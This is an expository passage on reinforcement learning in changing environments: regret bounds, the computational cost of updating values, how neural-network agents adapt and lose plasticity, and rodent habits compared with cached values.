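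In a fixed environment, standard UCB tries each inferior action a number of times proportional to ln T, the slowest growth that a consistently good learner can achieve. By the theorem, its loss in some changed environment must then be at least proportional to T/ln T. The same is true of an ε-greedy agent whose ε shrinks as c/n, because it also explores only about ln T times. Garivier and Moulines show that their two forgetting versions of UCB keep the loss within a logarithmic factor of √T if the differences between actions are fixed. The designer must know roughly how the number of changes grows with the length of the run, but need not know the length itself, because the agent can readjust its settings each time the run doubles in length.

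### Relearning a large table

An agent that knew when each change would happen could still lose reward while relearning. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a tabular environment with abrupt changes in which its dynamic regret is at least a constant times

√(S·A·H³·N·T)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, N the number of changes and T the number of episodes. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

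The constructed environments change at equal intervals, so knowing when the changes happen doesn't help the agent. Each episode starts in a waiting state. The agent decides when to leave it, then chooses a path through a branching tree of states to one of the leaves. Its action at the leaf leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step late in the episode, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Rewards start at the same step no matter when the agent leaves the waiting state, so waiting doesn't reduce the total reward it can collect.

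Almost every combination of leaf, action and time step gives a ½ chance of reaching the good state. One combination always gives a slightly better chance, ½ + ε. In some periods, another gives ½ + 2ε, and the proof places it where the algorithm would try it least. The first combination never gets worse, so the learner's difficulty is again noticing an improvement elsewhere.

The number of combinations is roughly proportional to S·A·H, so in a stable period of about T/N episodes, the algorithm tries the least-tried combination at most about T/(N·S·A·H) times. If ε is about √(S·A·H·N/T), the algorithm can't reliably detect the improvement from so few tries. It then loses about εH per episode, which adds up to √(S·A·H³·T/N) per period and √(S·A·H³·N·T) over the whole run.

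Doubling the number of changes multiplies the bound by √2, or about 1.41. There are then twice as many periods, but each is half as long and adds about 0.71 times as much loss. As with RestartQ-UCB's bound, the average loss per episode doesn't shrink in longer runs if changes keep occurring at a steady rate.

The unavoidable loss can still be small. For a problem with 24 states, four actions, 12 steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, the proof guarantees a loss of about 700 with ten stable periods and about 950 with 20. (The printed formula gives twice these figures because one step of the proof drops a factor of ½.) With ten periods, the best policy would earn about 150,000, so the guaranteed loss is less than 1% of that.

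### Abrupt changes compared with drift

For environments limited by a variation budget Δ, Mao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

(S·A·Δ)^(1/3) · H^(2/3) · T^(2/3)

where T now counts steps instead of episodes. The larger power of T reflects the number of small changes that a budget allows. Ignoring H, a change can stay hidden in each of N periods if its size is about √(S·A·N/T). Together, N such changes use up a budget of N√(S·A·N/T). Setting this equal to Δ gives N = (Δ²T/(S·A))^(1/3), and putting that N into √(S·A·N·T) gives (S·A·Δ)^(1/3) T^(2/3). RestartQ-UCB sets its number of restarts by the same formula, apart from the power of H.

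Doubling the budget raises the drift bound by only 26%. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that neither bound follows from the other. A single large change can use up a big budget, and thousands of tiny changes can fit within a small one.

| | Abrupt changes | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | √(S·A·H³·N·T), T in episodes | (S·A·Δ)^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3), T in steps |
| Closest method | DARLING with a near-optimal base learner | RestartQ-UCB |
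| Remaining gap | logarithmic factors | H^(1/3) and logarithmic factors |
| What the guarantee needs | well-separated changes, and random actions that can reach every state at every step | a known variation budget |

For abrupt changes, DARLING's upper bound matches the lower bound in form, but as stated, the two bounds cover different environments. In the environments used to prove the lower bound, the agent is always in the good or bad state by the end of the episode, so it can't reach the other states at that point. This breaks DARLING's assumption about reachable states, though its bound might hold under a weaker assumption. MASTER's claimed bound doesn't need DARLING's assumptions, but it is H times larger than the lower bound, and its proof is disputed.

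### Computing the new values

If the agent is told exactly what has changed, it needs no further data, but it still has to compute the new values. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study how much computation this takes.

In their problem, the algorithm has a complete model of the environment. In each round, someone changes one action in one state, either by altering its reward or by moving probability from one next state to another. Recording the change takes constant time, since it affects only a few numbers in the model. The algorithm must then give an approximate value for the starting state, without updating the whole table. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that in the worst case, the average time per change must be at least

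(S·A·H)^(1 − o(1))

where o(1) shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The time is therefore almost proportional to the size of the table. If each action has only a few possible next states, recalculating every value takes about as long, so there is no shortcut much faster than starting again. This holds even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best policy is ever worth at least H/4 or always at most H/100. It also holds for keeping a nearly optimal policy.

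The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved but widely accepted conjecture about logical formulas with n true-or-false variables and at most k terms in each clause. Checking every assignment of the variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis is that no method can reduce the exponent by a fixed fraction for every k. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If it is false, the proof no longer rules out a fast way to update values.

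The proof shows that a fast update method would also solve a problem about sets faster than the hypothesis allows. The problem involves two collections of n sets, the Bs and the Cs, all drawn from a small pool of elements. The task is to tell whether some C lies entirely inside some B, or whether every C has only a tiny overlap with every B. Under the hypothesis, this takes close to n² steps, about as long as comparing every pair.

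In the matching environment, the agent chooses a set B and moves to a random element of it. It gets a reward only if that element is also in the current set C. The B with the highest value is therefore the one that overlaps most with C. Moving on to the next C changes only the few entries for the elements. If processing each change took much less than n steps, running through all the Cs would take much less than n² steps. The full proof stacks several layers of this environment to turn a small difference in value into a large one.

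Adding an action is much easier, because a new option can raise the values of states but never lower them. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that passes an increase back to earlier states only when it is large enough to matter. Keeping the error below e takes time proportional to H⁵/e³ per added action, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. With H = 10 and e = 1, that is 100,000, so the method saves time only in very large tables. If the error must shrink in proportion to 1/T over T additions, the time per addition is again almost proportional to T.

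Raising an existing reward changes the best values in the same way as adding a better copy of the action, so it should be equally easy to process. Improvements therefore take little computation to process, while losses may take far more, even though an agent misses improvements more easily than losses.

Papadimitriou and Peng suggest exploring more after each change, then restarting from scratch once exploration brings little further benefit. Their theorem gives only limited support for restarting, because it shows that updating can take almost as long as starting again, not that it takes longer. It is therefore no reason to discard a table that is still mostly right.

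### What structure and advance notice can save

An agent that knows when changes happen can avoid the loss from failing to notice them. In Garivier and Moulines' environments, it could restart standard UCB at each announcement, and its loss would grow with ln T instead of √T. This works because the differences between actions stay the same size however long the run is. In the environments from *DARLING*, the differences shrink as the run gets longer, so the loss from relearning is proportional to √T even with announcements.

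Knowing where a change could have happened helps in both cases. If only k combinations in the *DARLING* construction could have improved, the same argument gives a bound of order H√(kNT). The 24-state example has 256 combinations, and narrowing them to ten would cut the guaranteed loss from about 700 to about 140. Simple environments can also require much less computation. When a reward changes at the end of a corridor, the agent only has to recalculate the entries that lead there, of which there are three in the two-route example. The hardness result doesn't establish how common the difficult cases are in practice.

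A larger reduction is possible if states share structure. Gerogiannis and colleagues also study environments in which every reward and transition probability is a weighted sum of d known features. The lower bound is then of order d√(H³NT), regardless of the number of states. With a million states and four actions, √(S·A) is 2,000, whereas with 20 features the corresponding factor is 20. A Q-table doesn't benefit from this, because it stores each entry separately. It is not known whether shared structure also makes updating values computationally easier. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that a similar hardness result holds with shared structure.

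## Do neural networks and animals show the same failure?

Much of the explanation so far also applies to agents that store their values in a neural network, because they too update one estimate from another and learn little about actions they avoid. Networks also have problems of their own because all their values depend on the same weights. Well-trained rats show something similar when they keep working for food they no longer want, although stored values are not the only possible explanation.

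### From a table to a network

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a state as input and outputs a value for each action. Training adjusts its weights so that the value of the chosen action moves towards the same kind of target as in tabular Q-learning. The target's maximum over next actions comes from an older, frozen copy of the network, so the target lags a little further behind. In the tests by Störck and colleagues, DQN failed to adapt, probably because its exploration schedule was not designed for a changing environment.

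Agents that use neural networks can also fail to discover improvements in their environment. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment with neural networks and trains on imagined runs. The agent adapted fully when lava in a grid maze became harmful, but it never found the shortcut that opened when deadly lava became safe. Tabular agents had shown the same contrast in Sutton's blocking and shortcut mazes. In a separate comparison of exploration methods, some found a shortcut of this kind and others never did.

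Shared weights can even make a change for the worse hard to correct. Suppose a very simple network computes the two values at the start cell of the two-route example as

Q(left) = w₀ + w₁ and Q(right) = w₀ + w₂

The value of going left starts at 8.1 and the value of going right at 4.05, and then the left reward falls to 0. Each update after a left trip changes w₀ and w₁ equally, so the value of going right falls by half as much as the value of going left. When the value of going left has dropped to 4, the value of going right is 2. A greedy agent using these weights would keep going left forever, and only trips to the right could restore the value of going right. A greedy agent with a table would switch after 27 trips.

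Sharing can also help, for instance if both rewards have fallen and the agent has visited only one corridor. But it can also cause unintended changes in values and in the policy. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a cycle in which these changes reinforce each other and bias later updates.

### Old experience in the replay buffer

DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. *GB-DQN* (2025) points out that Q-learning can use transitions from an outdated policy without correction, but that after a change the buffer mixes data from the old and new environments. The outdated rewards then slow DQN in correcting its values, as they do when a tabular agent replays old trips.

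In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) tested what an agent should discard when its environment changes. Yang first trained the newer DreamerV3 to control a simulated walking robot under normal conditions, then either doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength and compared three responses to the change. The table gives the average return per episode over three runs.

| Response | Double gravity, first 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 | Half motor strength, first 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 |
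|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 268 | 256 | 172 | 173 |
| Reset the learned dynamics | 171 | 441 | 183 | 440 |
| Discard old transitions | 323 | 459 | 278 | 467 |

The agent recovered fastest when it discarded all but the latest 10,000 transitions. In these comparisons, the response began at the known moment of the change. In a further test with doubled gravity, a CUSUM detector monitoring the model's prediction errors detected the change 200 to 1,000 frames late, and the agent recovered just as well.

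Yang blames stale data for the first agent's failure, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the agent in the second row, which reset its dynamics, also discarded old transitions. If it kept them, stale data can't be the whole reason, because a fresh model trained on the same data nearly caught up. The evidence is also limited because all the runs started from a single trained agent. They ended 90,000 frames after the change, so the first agent might have recovered later.

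When gravity increased by only 50%, the agent that kept its old transitions did better. It recovered to about 900, its level before the change, while the agent that discarded them levelled off at about 716. As with a Q-table, clearing the buffer helps when most of its contents have become wrong.

An agent can also keep old transitions and prioritize those that the change has affected least. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) tested this on four simulated control tasks, where it improved performance by 11.54% over other replay methods.

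### Experiments on local change

A harder test is whether an agent can learn about a change in one place and adjust its behaviour everywhere else. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed an experiment for this, called Local Change Adaptation. In their simplest version, a grid of 25 by 4 cells has an exit at each end. The experiment has three phases:

1. The first exit pays 4 and the second pays 2. The agent trains until it has learned to head for the first exit from most of the grid.
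2. The first exit's reward falls to 1. The agent trains only in a small area around that exit, which it can't leave.
3. The agent trains on the whole grid. At intervals, the researchers start it near the middle and check whether it reaches the second exit within 40 steps.

A Q-table can't pass this test without further training. During the second phase the agent updates only the entries near the first exit, so all the other entries still lead it to that exit. Regret in the next table is the share of test runs that failed, summed over the training steps in the third phase.

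| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(0.95), which passes rewards back over many steps at once | 14,920 |
| One-step model, updating only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| One-step model, recomputing all values | 0 |
| Two-step model | 24,870 |
| Five-step model | 34,770 |

The models that predict several steps ahead do badly because their predictions assume that the agent will behave as it did in training, so they store part of the old policy. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a neural-network planner with record results on Atari games, in a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, but a good planner with an accurate model would have had a regret of 0.

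Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test so that an agent passes if its policy becomes nearly optimal across the whole environment while it trains only near the changed exit. Of three tabular planners, only one passed, which used a one-step model and updated randomly chosen states. The other two earned less than Sarsa, whose values outside the small training area did not reflect the change, so partly corrected values can be worse than consistently outdated ones. Sarsa still went to the first exit and received a reward of 1, while these two planners mostly moved back and forth and received nothing.

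Wan and colleagues then tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, another agent with a learned neural model, on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt when the reward at one target changed. When they kept their full replay buffer, their models continued to overestimate the reward at that target. When the researchers cleared the buffer, the models learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A simpler learner with a linear model, in which each update affected only a few other states, did adapt in a version of the car task.

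*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fix that changes which transitions the agent discards. When a new transition arrives and its neighbourhood already holds enough samples, the buffer removes the oldest sample in that neighbourhood instead of the oldest overall. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna-Q all came close to optimal performance, averaged over ten runs. In the car task, the buffer held about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer.

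Their measurements also show the effect of stale data. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the changed target, as an even mix of the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1 would give. The other target gave a reward of 2, so the changed one still looked better. If the prediction is an average of the stored rewards, more than two-thirds of the samples at the changed target would have to be new before it fell below 2.

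The method depends on a measure of distance between states, which the agent learns from random movement at the start and then keeps fixed. This suits tasks that are easy to explore and where only rewards change. If a wall appeared, the distances would change too. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) uses separate models for different parts of the environment, so retraining one leaves the others intact. This also let Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer agents adapt to local changes.

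The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cautions that the local-change test is narrow, since it covers one reward change in tasks that restart after every episode. Clearing the buffer failed in that test and worked in Yang's, but the results don't contradict each other because the conditions differed. Gravity affects Yang's robot everywhere, and the robot could collect new data throughout its task. In the local-change test, most of the old data were still correct and the agent had no way to replace them.

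### Networks that stop learning

Unlike a table with a constant step size, a network can become harder to change the longer it trains. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the networks did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. The tasks had not become harder, so the networks had become worse at learning.

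They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with PPO, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant. It rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Outdated values can't explain this second collapse, because the environment never changed.

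Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found a more familiar cause, reduced exploration. PPO picks each of the ant's movements from a bell curve. Training also adjusts the curve's width, σ, and a smaller σ means less exploration. Over 100 runs of ordinary PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward. One successful remedy, which penalises large weights, also kept σ from collapsing. Ordinary PPO performed about as well when it was given the same schedule of σ without the weight penalty.

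The ant's failure therefore resembles that of a tabular agent whose ε has shrunk, but a shrinking σ does more than reduce exploration. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it also makes the training updates larger and less stable. Reducing the learning rate to compensate prevented the collapse, but the reward then stalled at about 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Their explanation doesn't apply to the image tasks, where the network chooses no actions and has no σ.

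They also locked one joint of a robot arm after training. Agents that reset σ to its starting value, much as MORPHIN resets ε, learned the altered task far better than agents that continued without the reset. On a real arm with 50 target positions, the score was 0.045 with the reset and about −0.01 without it, but this test used only one trained policy per method.

Other work points to causes inside the network. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary training can become trapped. A unit whose output no longer responds to its input receives no correction, and two units that have become copies of each other can receive identical corrections and stay copies. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the problem to shifting data and targets, which shrink the network's updates and reduce the variety of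 directions in which it can learn. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026), the main failure in the hardest noisy tasks was unstable learning from TD errors rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

No single remedy for plasticity loss works everywhere. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it throughout their tests, including in simple grid worlds, and some established remedies did worse than no remedy. Restoring the ability to learn also doesn't protect old knowledge that is still correct. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduced plasticity loss in DQN by changing the function each unit computes, but the agent still couldn't make good use of what it had learned earlier.

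### Habits as stored values

Rats can show a failure much like the one in the local-change test. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The researchers then make the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to food it doesn't want.

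*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) summarises experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Rats that no longer want the food press much less after moderate training, but after extensive training they press about as often as rats that still want it.

Their explanation is that the brain has two ways of valuing actions. One stores (caches) a single number for each action, as a Q-table does. The number doesn't record which food the action leads to, so it can't change when the food loses its appeal. The other calculates an action's value when needed by searching a model of what leads to what. Suppose the agent in the two-route example learned outside the maze that the left reward had become worthless. If it used a Q-table, the table would still contain 8.1, but if it searched a model,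 it would stop going left at once.

A Q-table alone doesn't predict the effect of extra training. It would be insensitive to the food's new value even after moderate training, and with a constant step size, longer training doesn't make its entries harder to correct. Daw and colleagues therefore propose that the brain can either search a model or use cached values, and that it uses whichever system is more certain about an action's value. Searching a model makes better use of limited experience, so the brain would rely on it early on. But each step of the search adds some error, and with enough training the cached value becomes more reliable.

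This also explains some exceptions. Extensively trained rats that can take two actions for two different foods still respond when a food loses value, because their experience is split between the actions, which leaves the cached values less certain. Going to the tray also seems to stay sensitive to a loss of value after long training, perhaps because it is one step closer to the food and needs less search, though the evidence for this is weaker.

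Brain injuries in rats support the division by showing that the two forms of control depend on partly different regions. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to the food's value even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, makes rats insensitive to it after only moderate training. These results don't establish what the striatum stores.

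The experiment also doesn't show how long a habit lasts once the rat experiences the results of its actions. A Q-learning agent would begin to correct its values as soon as it pressed the lever and received the unwanted food. The test deliberately prevents this, so it measures only whether the rat changes its behavior without new trials after the food loses its value.

### Changed rewards and changed sequences

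Between a Q-table and a full model lies the successor representation. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state in future, with later visits discounted. *Reward Bases* gives the resulting formula for a state's value:

V(x) = Σ M(x, y) r(y)

Here M(x, y) is the expected discounted number of visits to state y when starting from state x, and r(y) is the reward in y. If a reward changes, the agent only has to replace r(y) to bring every value up to date. But if the route between states changes, M is wrong until the agent relearns it.

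The two-route example shows the difference. Suppose the agent starts again from the first cell of each corridor and learns of one of two changes. Either the rewards at the ends of the corridors have been exchanged, or the connections have, so that each first cell now leads to the last cell of the other corridor. In both cases going right from the start is now worth 8.1 and going left 4.05. These are the values each learner holds before it returns to the start cell, assuming it has fully learned the change from the first cells onwards:

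| Learner | Rewards exchanged: left, right | Connections exchanged: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Q-table | 8.1, 4.05 | 8.1, 4.05 |
| Successor representation | 4.05, 8.1 | 8.1, 4.05 |
| Full model with search | 4.05, 8.1 | 4.05, 8.1 |

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this contrast to study people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes their design. Participants first saw two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then saw only the last two images of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting images, which they had not seen since the change.

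In two studies, people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. A learner with only cached values would have adjusted to neither, whereas an ideal planner would have adjusted equally well to both. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people may use stored predictions of future states, which would make some habits more flexible than the cached-value account allows.

A planner that learns about sequences slowly would show a similar pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compared the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers with those of several simulated learners, including a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the two-route example, such a planner would change its preference after seeing the exchanged rewards once in each corridor, but would need to see the exchanged connections twice.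 People's greater difficulty with changed sequences therefore does not by itself show that they store predictions of future states.

### Is a habit a stored value?

A rat that keeps pressing for a food it no longer values isn't taking the food into account, but this doesn't show that it has stored a value for pressing. A rat that simply repeated whatever it had done most often in that place would also keep pressing. If pressing stopped producing food, a cached value would fall with each press, whereas a pure tendency to repeat would grow stronger.

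Models of forgetting make the two harder to tell apart. Störck and colleagues trace their value-decay method to Ito and Doya (2009) and Beron and colleagues (2022), who modelled how rodents choose when conditions change. In these models, the animal updates the value of the action it takes, and the values of all other actions decay towards a baseline, often 0. Suppose a rat values two levers at 0.5 each, and the forgetting rate is 0.1. It presses the first lever ten times, and the rewards keep that lever's value at 0.5. The second lever's value falls to 0.17, although the rat has learned nothing new about it. Under softmax choice with a temperature of 0.1, the rat now picks the first lever 96% of the time.

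Forgetting towards 0 therefore makes the animal repeat its choices, much as a habit would. With a baseline above 0.5, the neglected lever would become more attractive and the animal would go back to it. A forgetting model may therefore predict an animal's choices well because the animal tends to repeat recent actions, not because its stored values fade.
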